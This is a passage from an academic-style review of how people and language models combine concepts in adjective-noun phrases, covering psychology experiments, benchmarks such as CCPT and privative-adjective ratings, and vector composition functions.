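Small spoons are more typical than large ones among spoons in general, but large spoons are much more typical among wooden spoons. If "wooden" changed only the votes for material, "wooden spoon" would keep the size votes of "spoon", and small wooden spoons would still be more typical than large ones.

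Results for 19 of the 20 nouns broke the model's rule that an adjective should affect only the attribute it describes. Medin and Shoben also derived six predictions from the model about the order of the ratings. The students' ratings contradicted 63% of them, while random ratings would contradict half. But Medin and Shoben had picked adjective pairs they expected to be correlated, so the experiment shows that people use such correlations, not how common the correlations are. Medin and Shoben argue that they are very common. For example, a red apple is less likely than other apples to be wormy, and large tropical fish are more aggressive and dig more than small ones.

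Hampton (1996), in *Conceptual combination*, objects that no theory of combination should have to predict the spoon result, since people can learn that wooden spoons are large only from actual spoons. I think this reasonably defends selective modification as a theory of unfamiliar phrases, but it leaves many everyday phrases unexplained.

The spoon result is compatible with the additive hypothesis, because a fixed vector for "wooden" could include some "large" along with the material. The hypothesis would have a problem if the same adjective had to shift the same attribute in opposite directions for different nouns, and Medin and Shoben give an example. Larger animals often live longer, but larger dogs have shorter lives than small ones, so no fixed vector for "large" could get the lifespan right for both "animal" and "dog".

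The second experiment tested more directly whether an adjective's effect depends on the noun. Forty-six students saw sets of three phrases, such as white, grey and black clouds, and chose the most similar pair. The experiment combined each of 16 sets of adjectives with three different nouns, but no student saw the same set with more than one noun.

| Noun | Chose white and grey | Chose grey and black |
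|---|---|---|
| Cloud | 43% | 57% |
| Bear | 23% | 77% |
| Hair | 73% | 27% |

Students most often chose brass and gold for railings (50%) but gold and silver for coins (66%). Eighty-seven percent chose blue and green for eyes, and 12% chose them for shoes. In 13 of the 16 sets, changing the noun moved the choices by at least 20 percentage points.

If the vectors were additive and people judged similarity by distance, this could not happen, because the noun cancels out:

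h(white, cloud) − h(grey, cloud) = a(white) − a(grey)

White and grey would be equally far apart for clouds, bears and hair. The original selective modification model has the same problem, because nothing in it makes white closer to grey for one noun than for another.

One possible explanation is that people give different attributes more weight for different nouns. Medin and Shoben accept this for the metals, where colour matters more for railings and value matters more for coins. It works less well for white, grey and black, which lie on a single scale, because giving that scale more weight would widen the gaps between white and grey and between grey and black by the same proportion. Medin and Shoben suggest that people use what they know about causes. Hair turns grey and then white with age, while grey and black clouds both mean bad weather. Only about 15 students judged each noun, so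 the cloud percentages could easily have come out the other way, but the contrast between bears and hair is more secure.

In the third experiment, 24 students estimated how often things had an unlikely property, such as how many bananas in a hundred are straight. Medin and Shoben kept 15 pairs of phrases for which at least 20 of the 24 answered zero or one for both. Another 14 students rated, from 0 to 10, how far a thing with that property would still belong to its category. A straight banana scored 3.79 and a straight boomerang 1.14. A square cantaloupe scored 2.36 and a square basketball 0.21. In 14 of the 15 pairs, more students gave the higher rating to the phrase Medin and Shoben had expected to be more acceptable.

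Medin and Shoben conclude that a property can be equally common in two categories but more central to one of them. Being curved is more central to boomerangs than to bananas, for example, because the curve makes a boomerang come back. This is weaker evidence against the selective modification model than the other two results, because the model could treat being curved as more diagnostic of boomerangs. They find that explanation less plausible for the colours of cherries and blood (a yellow cherry scored 4.29 and yellow blood 1.86), but did not measure diagnosticity. Hampton's composite model can explain the findings more easily because it already treats some attributes as necessary.

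Medin and Shoben propose that people build a combined concept from remembered examples and knowledge of causes. Anyone who recalls a few wooden spoons will notice that they are large, but few people can remember a straight boomerang, so they need more than examples to understand that phrase.

### Which properties come to mind first

Springer and Murphy (1992), in *Feature Availability in Conceptual Combination*, timed people as they judged whether sentences such as "Peeled apples are round" and "Peeled apples are white" were true. Apples are round whether or not they are peeled, but "white" is a property of the whole phrase, since neither apples nor peeled things are white in general. If people looked up what they knew about each word before combining the two, "round" should be easier to verify. But in three experiments "white" was easier, even when the words appeared extremely rapidly.

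Swinney, Love and colleagues (2007), in *Conceptual Combination During Sentence Comprehension*, found the opposite order, with properties of the noun becoming active before emergent properties of the combination. They took this as support for compositionality. The study used cross-modal priming, in which people listen to a sentence and respond to a word on a screen partway through. A fast response suggests that the sentence has already brought a related idea to mind.

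Both results can be right, because the tasks measure different things. Priming detects what is active while the person is still listening. Verifying a sentence takes around two seconds, so "round" could come to mind first and "white" could still be easier to confirm. Rapid presentation doesn't rule this out, because it shortens reading time but not answering time.

*Relevance and Feature Accessibility in Combined Concepts* (Estes and Glucksberg, 1999) offers a reason why people confirm "white" more easily than "round" for peeled apples. Speakers usually add a modifier for a purpose, so people who hear "peeled apples" look for whatever distinguishes them from other apples. If so, making the noun's properties relevant should remove the advantage. In one experiment, people read a short story before each sentence. In one version, a couple who had no balls for lawn bowls used peeled apples instead.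 In the other, a chef used them in a colourful centrepiece. A second experiment had no stories but added "even" to some sentences, as in "Even peeled apples are round".

| | Noun properties ("round") | Phrase properties ("white") |
|---|---|---|
| Sentence alone | 2,137 ms | 1,835 ms |
| Sentence with "even" | 2,052 ms | 2,124 ms |
| After a story like the bowling one | 1,980 ms | 2,117 ms |
| After a story like the centrepiece one | 2,222 ms | 1,921 ms |

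The single word "even" was enough to reverse the order. Springer and Murphy's result therefore probably doesn't reflect a fixed sequence of steps in combining concepts, so it is weaker evidence against compositional theories than it first seemed. The "even" experiment had only 16 participants, but the one with stories had 36 and showed the same reversal.

Even reading a related phrase first can affect how quickly people judge a modified noun's properties. In *Contextual Activation of Features of Combined Concepts*, Estes and Glucksberg (1998) had people read a story that mentioned either whole apples or diced apples, then judge a sentence about peeled apples. People took 2,759 ms to judge noun properties such as "round" after a phrase that shared the property and 3,068 ms after one that did not. Some apparent effects of combination in these experiments may therefore be ordinary priming.

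Maguire and Cater (2007) found in three verification tasks that people retrieve basic knowledge about what kind of thing something is faster than they retrieve its more specific features. A listener might then start combining "peeled" with "apple" after registering little more than that an apple is a fruit. This is another possible explanation of how "white" could be ready before "round", but it fits less well with Swinney and colleagues' finding that features of the noun come first.

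Some modifiers change what kind of thing the noun refers to. Schumacher (2013), in *When combinatorial processing results in reconceptualization*, recorded the brain's electrical activity while people processed phrases like "the wooden turtle". The noun produced a late positive response, which Schumacher attributes partly to the effort of shifting its meaning from an animal to an object. This is consistent with listeners stretching the noun's meaning, as Partee proposes for "stone lion", after they have recognised the noun.

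### School furniture, happy children and pet birds

People say that a car seat is a kind of chair and that a chair is a kind of furniture, but not that a car seat is furniture. Hampton found the same inconsistency with modified nouns. People counted blackboards, for example, as school furniture but not as furniture. Many chose the statement "Some school furniture is not furniture" over "All school furniture is also furniture".

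On the standard account, school furniture should be a subset of furniture, because "school" is not a privative adjective like "fake". The result is also evidence against the idea that people form a combined category by going through examples of the noun and discarding those that don't fit the modifier. People who don't consider a blackboard furniture would not have it among their examples of furniture.

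Psychologists call it overextension when people accept an item as a member of a combination but exclude it from one of the parts, as they did with chess and "sports which are games". Across several pairs of categories, the probability that people accepted an item in the combination was roughly an average of its probabilities in the two parts. If the combination were an overlap of sets, that probability could be no higher than the lower of the two. People also judged "sports which are games" somewhat differently from "games which are sports", although the overlap of two sets doesn't depend on their order. Hampton (1997), in *Conceptual Combination: Conjunction and Negation of Natural Concepts*, found that people overextend negated conjunctions too.

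Hampton tested whether people are just inconsistent about borderline cases, using cartoon faces that varied from happy to sad and from child to adult. In the critical condition, every face was clearly a child but only borderline happy. People were more likely to classify the more typical children as happy children. If they had decided separately whether a face was happy and whether it was a child, how typical a child it was should have made no difference, because every face was clearly a child. Being a very typical child therefore made up for being only doubtfully happy. A very happy face did not make up for a doubtful age, however, so people don't always trade one category off against the other.

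Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman found a similar pattern in judgements of probability. After reading about Linda, who held radical views as a student, people often judged her more likely to be a feminist bank teller than a bank teller. This cannot be correct, since every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Hampton argues that in both cases people judge how similar the example is to the combined concept.

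Hampton's ratings of pets, birds and pet birds came from a study of six conjunctions. He had people list the properties of each category and each conjunction, then had other people rate the pooled properties. Migrating was cancelled for pet birds because it conflicted with much of what people believed about pets. The emergent properties included talking and living in cages.

People may know about pet birds from memory, so unfamiliar combinations are better evidence that combining concepts creates new properties. When Kunda, Miller and Clare (1990) asked people about a Harvard-educated carpenter, they made up detailed stories explaining how someone could be both. Hampton's review of several studies found that this kind of reasoning produces new properties more readily for social categories than for objects or activities. A phrase like "red apple" may therefore have few new properties, so researchers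 who test language models only on such phrases could miss them.

### The modifier effect

Some typical properties of pets and birds conflict, but many modifiers seem irrelevant to the property in question. Being from Peru, for example, should not affect whether a duck has webbed feet. On the selective modification model, Peruvian ducks inherit webbed feet from the duck prototype, so people should be as confident that Peruvian ducks have webbed feet as they are that ducks do. Connolly, Fodor, Gleitman and Gleitman (2007) tested this and found that people are less confident when the noun is modified, which is known as the modifier effect.

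Connolly and colleagues wrote four versions of a sentence about each of 40 nouns and had people rate how likely each sentence was to be true on a ten-point scale. Each person saw only one version per noun. The typical modifiers described most members of the category, while the atypical ones did not and were chosen to be irrelevant to the property in the sentence and to make unfamiliar phrases. Jönsson and Hampton (2012), in *The modifier effect in within-category induction*, repeated the experiment in London with 29 students and the same 160 sentences.

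| Modifier | Example | Connolly and colleagues | Jönsson and Hampton |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Ducks have webbed feet | 8.36 | 8.31 |
| Typical | Quacking ducks have webbed feet | 7.71 | 7.51 |
| Atypical | Baby ducks have webbed feet | 6.91 | 6.59 |
| Two atypical | Baby Peruvian ducks have webbed feet | 6.48 | 6.27 |

Connolly and colleagues concluded that people do not use the noun's prototype as a default for the phrase. This fits Fodor's view that a concept is an unstructured symbol. On that view, people can be certain only that blue apples are blue and are apples. They would need further reasoning to decide whether blue apples are sweet, and would be unwise to assume it.

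Jönsson and Hampton replied with two tests. The first checked whether properties keep their order of likelihood when the noun is modified. If people carry properties over from the prototype but become less confident in them generally, the properties most likely for the plain noun should also be among the most likely for the modified one. The two sets of ratings correlated at 0.41 for one atypical modifier and 0.42 for two. The ratings had a reliability of only about 0.6, so even a perfect relationship would have produced a correlation of about 0.6. For typical modifiers the correlation was 0.26, which was not statistically significant.

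Next, they showed 40 people the plain and modified sentences side by side and asked which was more likely to be true.

| Modifier | Plain sentence more likely | Modified sentence more likely | Equally likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 23% | 8% | 69% |
| Atypical | 36% | 2% | 62% |
| Two atypical | 37% | 3% | 60% |

People usually said that the modifier made no difference, as default inheritance predicts. Jönsson and Hampton then asked them to explain the answers in which they had preferred one sentence. When people had preferred the plain sentence, 45% of their explanations were about what it would be sensible to say, for example that there is no point in mentioning that penguins are flightless because they all are. Another 19% drew on knowledge, such as one person's belief that edible catfish would have had their whiskers removed. Only 14% expressed doubt about an unfamiliar kind of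 thing, as in "Brazil could have black doves".

The first kind of explanation is a reason to judge the sentences equally likely, as some people acknowledged. It seems to account for nearly all of the effect for typical modifiers. Doubt about unfamiliar kinds, the explanation that best fits the argument of Connolly and colleagues, accounted for fewer than 7% of all decisions about atypical modifiers.

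Jönsson and Hampton also point out that the effect depends on whether the modifier is typical. An unstructured symbol for "duck" contains nothing about what is typical of ducks, so people must be consulting something like a prototype. This is a good argument, but it does not show that they consult the prototype while combining the concepts. Connolly and colleagues allow for people reasoning after combining the concepts, and Jönsson and Hampton concede that all their results are compatible with a simple combination followed by reasoning.

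The effect also counts against the existing prototype models. Selective modification could explain a drop, because giving more weight to colour leaves relatively less for other properties, but it predicts the same drop for red apples and blue apples, since "red" and "blue" increase the weight of colour equally. In the composite model, speed should matter less for Namibian zebras because Namibian things are not especially fast. The same should be true of striped zebras, since striped things are not especially fast either, yet people rate the properties of striped zebras as more likely.

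Jönsson and Hampton suggest two other explanations. A blue apple may be less similar to ordinary apples, or people may be unsure because they can't remember seeing one. In later work with Alessia Passanisi, they found that without a supportive context the effect was just as strong for "Jungle ravens are birds" as for "Jungle ravens are black". I think this is the most important result for interpreting the effect, because it means the drop is probably a general loss of confidence rather than a failure to inherit typical properties.

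### A benchmark for language models

If a language model combined concepts as people do, it would add the modifier's properties to the noun's, but it would also weaken some of the noun's properties, remove others, and introduce new ones that neither concept has alone.

Some of these changes reveal more about the vectors than others. A sum could weaken the noun's properties, because adding any other vector reduces the noun's share of the total. It could also remove a property such as migration, if the vector for "pet" reduced that property for every animal. New properties are harder to explain with a sum. Peeled apples are white but peeled carrots are orange, so a fixed vector for "peeled" cannot supply both colours. A model that represents peeled apples as white must either include an interaction term when it combines the vectors or compute the colour later from the sum.

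People's judgments also depend on how they are asked. Irrelevant modifiers lowered ratings by about one and a half to two points when people saw one sentence at a time, but most people saw no difference when they compared the two sentences directly. A model that answered "equally likely" would match the direct comparison but could still fail to match the single-sentence ratings, so researchers need to give models the same task people had.

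## Behavioural tests of language models on modified nouns

Some of the older tests used plain nouns because early language models often lacked knowledge of their typical properties, such as that apples are red. Without that knowledge, a model can't infer that peeling an apple changes its colour.

### BERT and the properties of plain nouns

BERT, an early language model from Google, learned by filling in blanks in text. In *ALL Dolphins Are Intelligent and SOME Are Friendly*, Apidianaki and Garí Soler (2021) gave it sentences like "Most balloons are ___" for 509 nouns. People had listed typical properties of each noun, and BERT passed if one of their adjectives was among its ten most probable words for the blank. With the best wording, the larger version of BERT passed for 287 nouns (56.4%). With some other wordings, such as "A balloon is usually ___", it passed for fewer nouns than a list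 of the words that most often come before each noun in a large collection of text.

BERT also failed to distinguish properties that nearly all members of a category have from those that only some have. Bananas are healthy in general, but only some apples are red, so "all" should be a better guess in "___ bananas are healthy" than in "___ apples are red". On a scale where 1 means that "all" was always the top guess, the larger BERT model averaged 0.220 for the first kind of sentence and 0.221 for the second.

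The test was part of the problem, because it covered facts that writers seldom state, such as that bananas are yellow, and counted a sensible guess like "deadly" for a bomb as wrong if people had listed "lethal". After further training on pairs of sentences, BERT beat earlier methods at judging whether an added adjective changes what a sentence implies.

Some larger models had similar trouble. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?* cites work in which GPT-3 could not correctly answer questions such as whether someone's favourite new movie is their favourite movie. By 2024, models could answer questions about ordinary things well enough for researchers to test how putting a noun in a phrase affects the properties models assign to it.

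### Peeled apples and burned banknotes

Song, Lee and colleagues (2025) built CCPT, a dataset of 12,315 pairs of a noun phrase and a property, for *Is a Peeled Apple Still Red?* The property is a component property in 8,201 pairs, emergent in 2,501 and cancelled in 1,613. For example, "red" is a component property of "apple on a toothpick" and "unstable" is an emergent one, while "crisp" is a cancelled property of "rotten apple".

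The phrases came from comparisons in books, news and other text, such as a remark that an economy was as unstable as an apple on a toothpick. Most are unusual. The two words in a typical phrase occur together about half as often as chance would predict, whereas those in the two-word entries of a standard database of concepts occur together about 55 times as often as chance. GPT-4o-mini proposed most of the properties, and paid annotators classified them. The annotators often disagreed about the candidate emergent and cancelled properties (agreement of 0.31 and 0.41, where 1 is perfect), so some labels are debatable.

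Song and colleagues set three tasks. In property induction, the model receives a phrase and must name an emergent or cancelled property. In noun phrase completion, it receives a head noun and a property and must add a modifier that makes the property emerge. For "apple" and "rare", "a blue apple" is a good answer. In type prediction, it receives a phrase and a property and must classify the property as emergent, component, cancelled or unrelated.

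To score the first two tasks, GPT-4o rated how strongly the head noun, the modifier and the whole phrase each have the property. The emergence score is

E = R(phrase) − max(R(head noun), R(modifier))

with negative results set to zero. Suppose "white" gets 90 for "peeled apple", 30 for "apple" and 20 for "peeled". The emergence score is then 60. The cancellation score reverses the subtraction. GPT-4o's ratings correlated at 0.85 with people's ratings of the same items.

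Average scores for six models, answering without any special method, were as follows:

| | Naming an emergent property | Naming a cancelled property | Completing a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 41.6 | 50.3 | 21.1 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 40.2 | 52.7 | 24.5 |
| GPT-4o | 40.8 | 55.5 | 20.4 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 43.6 | 59.8 | 24.2 |
| o1-mini | 42.1 | 61.3 | 24.5 |
| o1 | 43.5 | 68.4 | 32.6 |
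| Students | 49.2 | 58.6 | 38.0 |
| The dataset's own answers | 58.4 | 69.5 | 59.9 |

The students beat every model at naming emergent properties and completing phrases, but three models beat them at naming cancelled properties. There were only five students, but when human judges rescored 30 items, GPT-4o still scored lower than the students on phrase completion, 20.4 to 39.0.

The models usually found phrases that had the required property, but too often one of the words already had it. In phrase completion, GPT-4o's phrases scored 69.8 for having the property, close to the students' 72.5. The word in each phrase with more of the property scored 53.1 for GPT-4o and 36.4 for the students. In one example from the instructions, the task is to make a banknote useless, and "burned banknote" is a bad answer because "burned" suggests uselessness by itself. "Brown apple" is a good answer for "unappetizing"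 because neither "brown" nor "apple" suggests it.

A model that could only add up the properties of the words would be expected to make this mistake, but the type prediction results suggest another explanation. GPT-4o was 82.6% accurate at telling whether a phrase had a property, but only 56.4% accurate at telling which type of property it was. It labelled 59.6% of component properties as emergent. On the three types that people also classified, GPT-4o averaged 57%, compared with 81% for the majority vote of human raters. GPT-4o therefore often correctly identified that the phrase had the property, but not that the property came from one of the words. Someone who combines concepts well could make the same mistake, because the task also requires comparing the phrase with each of its parts.

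The models could also produce better answers than they usually gave. Taking the best of five attempts raised o1's scores to 60.9, 78.9 and 49.7, all above the students', although choosing the best answer after scoring would improve anyone's results.

### Spreading activation

Song and colleagues improved several of the scores with a method based on spreading activation, a theory from the 1970s in which thinking of one concept makes related concepts easier to bring to mind. For a peeled apple, the method starts with "peeled" and "apple" and collects concepts related to each, either from the model or from ConceptNet, a public database of associations. The model discards those that have little to do with the original pair, and the process repeats with the rest. It stops when the set changes by less than 10% or after about five rounds. The model then uses the final set to answer.

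With ConceptNet as the source, GPT-4o's scores rose from 40.8 to 45.8 for emergent properties, from 55.5 to 63.3 for cancelled properties and from 20.4 to 26.9 for phrase completion. Telling GPT-4o to think step by step raised them less, to 42.4, 57.6 and 23.1. Most of the improvement came in the first round of associations. Discarding irrelevant concepts mattered most for cancelled properties. Without that step, the score was 55.6, almost the same as the original 55.5.

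All three versions of the method slightly lowered Qwen2.5's phrase completion score, although Song and colleagues say that the method improves performance on all the generative tasks. The gains for the other models fit theories such as concept specialization, in which people use background knowledge to work out a phrase's properties, but they don't show that a model does anything similar when it answers without the method's help.

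How models compare with people also depends heavily on the task. In *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans*, Schapiro, Jagadish and colleagues (2025) gave 75 people and a range of models tasks that included blending two concepts into a new one. People scored below nearly every model on every task, though blending was the hardest for both. One in five of the models' invented concepts reused properties that another model had invented for the same item. People may have done better on CCPT because its rule that neither word may already have the property is much narrower than asking for a good blend.

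### Counterfeit watches and homemade cats

CCPT tests whether a rotten apple is still crisp, but not whether it is still an apple. *Is artificial intelligence still intelligence?*, by Hayley Ross, Kathryn Davidson and Najoung Kim, covers the second kind of question. It uses human ratings of 798 adjective–noun pairs, which combine 102 nouns with six typically privative adjectives, such as "fake" and "counterfeit", and six typically subsective ones, such as "homemade" and "useful". About twelve people rated each pair by answering a question like "Is a counterfeit watch a watch?" on a five-point scale from "definitely not" to "definitely yes". The pairs include 180 that never occur in C4, a very large collection of web text, so these were probably new to both the people and the models.

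People generally accept a counterfeit watch as a watch but not a counterfeit dollar as a dollar. Context also affects whether the noun applies. A fake crowd of paid actors may count as a crowd, but one made of painted dummies on a film set is less likely to.

Ross and colleagues first gave models 28 of the pairs, each in two short contexts that pointed to opposite answers. The largest recent models they tested (Llama 3 70B, Qwen 2 72B and Mixtral) performed about as well as people. Every model except Llama 2 70B did about as well on new pairs as on common ones, although only six of the 28 were new. Llama 2 70B often chose "unsure", which counted as wrong.

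Without a context there is often no single correct answer, so Ross and colleagues compared a model's distribution over the five answers with the human distribution. They built the model's distribution from the probability it assigned to each answer and measured the difference using Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 when the two distributions are identical and 1 when they don't overlap.

| | Typically privative | Typically subsective | All pairs |
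|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 0.26 | 0.08 | 0.17 |
| Qwen 2 72B | 0.33 | 0.08 | 0.19 |
| Llama 2 70B | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Mixtral | 0.32 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.26 |
| Same probability for all five answers | 0.20 | 0.46 | 0.34 |

Llama 3 70B came within 0.25 of the human distribution for 75.3% of pairs, mostly those with adjectives like "useful", where nearly everyone answers "definitely yes". For adjectives like "fake", it did worse (0.26) than giving every answer the same probability (0.20). It answered "definitely yes" too often for these adjectives, and neither it nor Qwen used "unsure" as people did. Most models also answered "definitely yes" when asked whether artificial intelligence is still intelligence, while people tended to answer "probably yes".

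The models also matched people poorly when an adjective had an unusual effect. When asked whether a homemade cat is a cat, people spread their ratings evenly over the four lower answers, presumably because many imagined a toy. Every model except Qwen mostly answered "definitely yes", as if "homemade" worked the same way for cats as for other nouns. Llama 3 70B matched people equally well on common and rare pairs, but less well on pairs where people disagreed more.

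People disagree partly because they imagine different things, so a model's probabilities may not be the right thing to compare with a group's answers. To imitate this variation, Ross and colleagues had Llama 3 70B write twelve short stories about each pair and answer the question for each story. The match with people was worse overall (a divergence of 0.24 rather than 0.17), but for homemade cats the divergence fell from 1.00 to 0.33 because the model wrote about knitted and cardboard cats. The match also improved for fake legs, since many of the stories were about prosthetics.

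### Composition or analogy

People and models could answer these questions by analogy, without combining any meanings. For example, they could infer that a counterfeit scarf is probably still a scarf because a counterfeit watch is still a watch and both are accessories. In *Is analogy enough to draw novel adjective-noun inferences?*, Ross and colleagues tested this explanation with a simple program that stored the human ratings for 279 common adjective-noun pairs. It predicted the ratings for any other pair by averaging those of up to five similar stored pairs.

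For the new pairs, the program's lowest divergence from people was 0.25, compared with 0.17 for Llama 3 70B. Resampling the human ratings gives a divergence of about 0.05, so little of either figure is noise. The program did especially badly on "homemade money", because nearly all the homemade things in its memory were genuine examples of their kind. The program's errors explained only 12% of the pair-to-pair variation in how well Llama 3 70B matched people, so the two mostly failed on different pairs.

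Ross and colleagues also asked 143 people to answer by analogy for 96 pairs. People found an analogy 56.4% of the time, most often by keeping the adjective and changing the noun. Nobody found one for "fake impression". The participants' ratings were usually close to those from the original study, where people had reasoned freely (an average divergence of 0.16). But the two groups gave quite different ratings for "homemade money" and "homemade currency", so people in the original study probably didn't rely on analogy for those pairs.

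Ross and colleagues conclude that analogy cannot fully explain people's or models' answers, and that both probably use some form of composition. Their case is stronger for people, because the program's memory held only one pair with "knockoff" and none with "unimportant". Llama 3 was trained on an enormous amount of text, which could supply far better analogies. The University of Oxford's *Like humans, ChatGPT favours examples and ‘memories’* describes a study of an older model, GPT-J, which relied heavily on stored examples when turning unfamiliar adjectives into nouns. That task involves forming words rather than phrases, but the result is a reason not to dismiss analogy in language models.

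### Untested effects and newer models

Nobody seems to have published a test of whether language models show the modifier effect, the link between a spoon's material and its size, or the guppy effect. The closest work on the modifier effect is *Characterizing the Role of Similarity in the Property Inferences of Language Models* (2024), which gave models invented properties such as "daxable" and asked which members of a category would share them. The models' answers depended both on whether one noun was a kind of the other and on how similar the two nouns were. The study didn't include modified nouns, but if similarity also explains the modifier effect in people, as Jönsson and Hampton suggest it might, a model that relies on similarity could show the effect too.

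*The Pet-Fish problem on the World-Wide Web* (2010) gives some reason to expect a guppy effect in models, because it found a similar pattern in how words occur together on web pages. A model could learn that pattern from text without combining the concepts. A good test should also include combinations other than "pet fish", since *The Guppy Effect as Interference* (2012) notes that some produce the effect more strongly.

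Aerts, Aerts Arguëlles and colleagues (2025), in *Identifying Quantum Structure in AI Language*, gave ChatGPT and Gemini a test of concept combination designed for people, though it does not measure typicality. The test has four multiple-choice questions about "the animal acts", each offering two animals and two sounds. If the choice of animal never depended on which sounds were offered, and the choice of sound never depended on which animals were offered, a statistic calculated from the four answers could not exceed 2. For 81 people it was 2.42. Both models reached 4 in a guided conversation, but their scores were closer to the human score when they took the test 81 times.

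Aerts and colleagues interpret this result as a sign of quantum-like structure in the models' concepts, but familiar pairings of animals and sounds are a simpler explanation. Anyone who always picks a familiar pairing ("the horse whinnies", "the tiger growls", "the horse snorts", "the cat meows") scores 4, which is above even the quantum maximum of about 2.83. The result does mean that the models weren't choosing the animal and the sound separately.

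There also seem to be no published results for newer frontier models on CCPT or on the ratings Ross and colleagues used. The scores above come from models released in 2023 and 2024 and are probably out of date, since o1 was already well ahead of GPT-4o at completing phrases. Ross and colleagues needed the probability of each answer, so they could not test closed models such as GPT-4.

### Correct answers and the three hypotheses

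Suppose a model correctly answers that a counterfeit watch is a watch but a counterfeit dollar is not a dollar. As with "fake gun", later layers could produce that answer whether the model represents each phrase as a plain sum of its word vectors, applies "counterfeit" as a function to the noun, or gives each phrase its own point in the vector space.

The model might not use the noun's hidden state, since later tokens can attend to "counterfeit" and "dollar" separately. A reasoning model like o1 also writes intermediate steps before answering, so it may combine the two words over many tokens.

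If a model answers questions about a new pair well, it cannot be using a point stored for that exact phrase, but it may still be computing a new point whose location has no simple relation to the two words.

Wrong answers are just as hard to interpret. Llama 3 70B rated a homemade cat as definitely a cat, which suggests no interaction between "homemade" and "cat" in the model. But it also wrote the stories about knitted cats, so it could work out the unusual meaning in a more open-ended task. Dhar and colleagues run probes alongside entailment benchmarks so that they don't rely on answers alone. Behavioural results can still help researchers choose which phrases to examine this way. "Homemade cat" and "homemade cookies" are a better test than "red apple" and "red car", because the effect of "homemade" on people's answers depends strongly on the noun.

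## Predicting the vector of a phrase from the vectors of its words

Researchers can test whether a model's vector for "counterfeit dollar" is a sum, a point of its own or something in between by trying to predict it from the vectors of the two words. This is more direct than asking the model about counterfeit dollars, since its answers can't settle the question. Researchers first collect a vector for each word on its own and another for the whole phrase. They then choose a composition function, a rule for turning the two word vectors into a predicted phrase vector, and fit any adjustable numbers in it to example phrases. Finally, they measure how close the prediction is to the phrase's actual vector, ideally for phrases they left out of the fitting.

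Most studies measure the closeness of two vectors with cosine similarity, the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if the vectors point in the same direction, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions, whatever their lengths.

### From addition to matrices

The method is older than today's language models. Researchers used to build a word's vector by counting how often other words occurred near it, and they could build a phrase's vector in the same way. In *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, Mitchell and Lapata (2008) start from the idea that a phrase's vector could depend on its two words' vectors, the grammatical relation between the words, and background knowledge. They then set background knowledge aside and study one grammatical relation at a time, which leaves p = f(u, v), where p is the phrase's vector and u and v are the words' vectors.

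Mitchell and Lapata (2010) illustrate the simplest functions with the phrase "practical difficulty". They give each word a vector of five invented counts: u = (0, 6, 2, 10, 4) for "practical" and v = (1, 8, 4, 4, 0) for "difficulty".

| Function | Formula | Prediction for "practical difficulty" |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | p = u + v | (1, 14, 6, 14, 4) |
| Weighted addition | p = αu + βv, with α = 0.4 and β = 0.6 | (0.6, 7.2, 3.2, 6.4, 1.6) |
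| Multiplication | pᵢ = uᵢvᵢ | (0, 48, 8, 40, 0) |
| Dilation | p = (u·u)v + (λ − 1)(u·v)u, with λ = 2 | (156, 1824, 816, 1584, 384) |

(The paper itself prints 5.6 for the second entry of the weighted sum and swaps the two multipliers in the dilation example.)

With addition, an entry that is large for either word stays large. Multiplication keeps only what the words share, so the last entry, which is 4 for "practical" and 0 for "difficulty", is 0 in the product. Dilation splits the vector for "difficulty" into a part that points the same way as "practical" and a part at right angles to it, then stretches the first part by a factor of λ. Here u·v, the sum of the products of matching entries, is 96, and u·u is 156.

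The psychologist Walter Kintsch proposed restoring background knowledge by adding the vector of a related word to the sum, such as "problem" for "practical difficulty". This resembles the spreading activation that Song and colleagues later used with language models.

Addition and multiplication both ignore word order, so "houseboat" and "boathouse" get the same vector. Mitchell and Lapata repeat an example of two sentences that contain exactly the same words, so their word vectors have the same sum. In one, an office worker with a drinking problem hits the bottle, and in the other, a drunken office manager hits a sales worker with a bottle. Weighted addition and dilation treat the two words differently, so they avoid this problem for two-word phrases.

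In 2008, Mitchell and Lapata tested the functions against ratings from 49 people, who judged, for example, whether "the sales slumped" is more like "the sales declined" or "the sales slouched". Multiplication matched the ratings better than addition did. But multiplication did much worse than addition when Baroni and Zamparelli (2010), in *Nouns are vectors, adjectives are matrices*, used the functions to predict a phrase's own vector.

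Baroni and Zamparelli wanted to put into practice the idea from formal semantics that an adjective is a function on the noun. Their formula is

p = Bv

where v is the noun's vector and B is a matrix that belongs to one adjective. The adjective's own vector plays no part. To learn the matrix for "green", they compared the vectors of nouns with the vectors of the same nouns after "green", using a collection of 2.8 billion words. A matrix can, at least in principle, turn the features of concrete nouns into colour (a green chair) and the features of abstract nouns into politics (a green initiative).

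They tested 26,440 phrases made from 36 adjectives and 1,420 nouns. For each phrase, they fitted the adjective's matrix without using that phrase, then predicted the phrase's vector. They ranked about 41,000 actual vectors by how close they were to the prediction. A perfect prediction would rank the phrase's own vector first.

| Method | Median rank of the correct phrase |
|---|---|
| A matrix for each adjective | 170 |
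| Addition | 257 |
| The noun's vector, unchanged | 448 |
| Multiplication | 1,000 or worse |
| One fitted map for all adjectives | 1,000 or worse |

The matrices did best, but for 27% of phrases the correct vector was not in the top 1,000. Some of these phrases were rare, so their own vectors may have been unreliable. The 36 adjectives included no privative ones such as "fake", for which a matrix should have the greatest advantage over a sum.

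Multiplication did badly even on the vectors that suited it best. Baroni and Zamparelli compressed the vectors to 300 entries for the other methods but kept all 10,000 for multiplication, which scored better that way. They suspect that negative entries in the compressed vectors lowered its score, because the product of two large entries with opposite signs is a large negative number. Vectors from neural networks also contain negative entries.

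### Which functions count as additive

In plain addition, the adjective has to contribute the vector it has as a word on its own. The additive hypothesis allows "red" to contribute any vector, as long as that vector is the same for every noun, so poor results for plain addition are not evidence against the hypothesis.

A more appropriate test multiplies each word's vector by a fitted matrix and adds the results:

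p = W₁u + W₂v + b

The formula with W₁ and W₂ is still additive, because one term depends only on the adjective and the other only on the noun. It also accounts for word order, because W₁ and W₂ can differ. Baroni and Zamparelli's formula is not additive, because each adjective's matrix can transform the differences between nouns differently.

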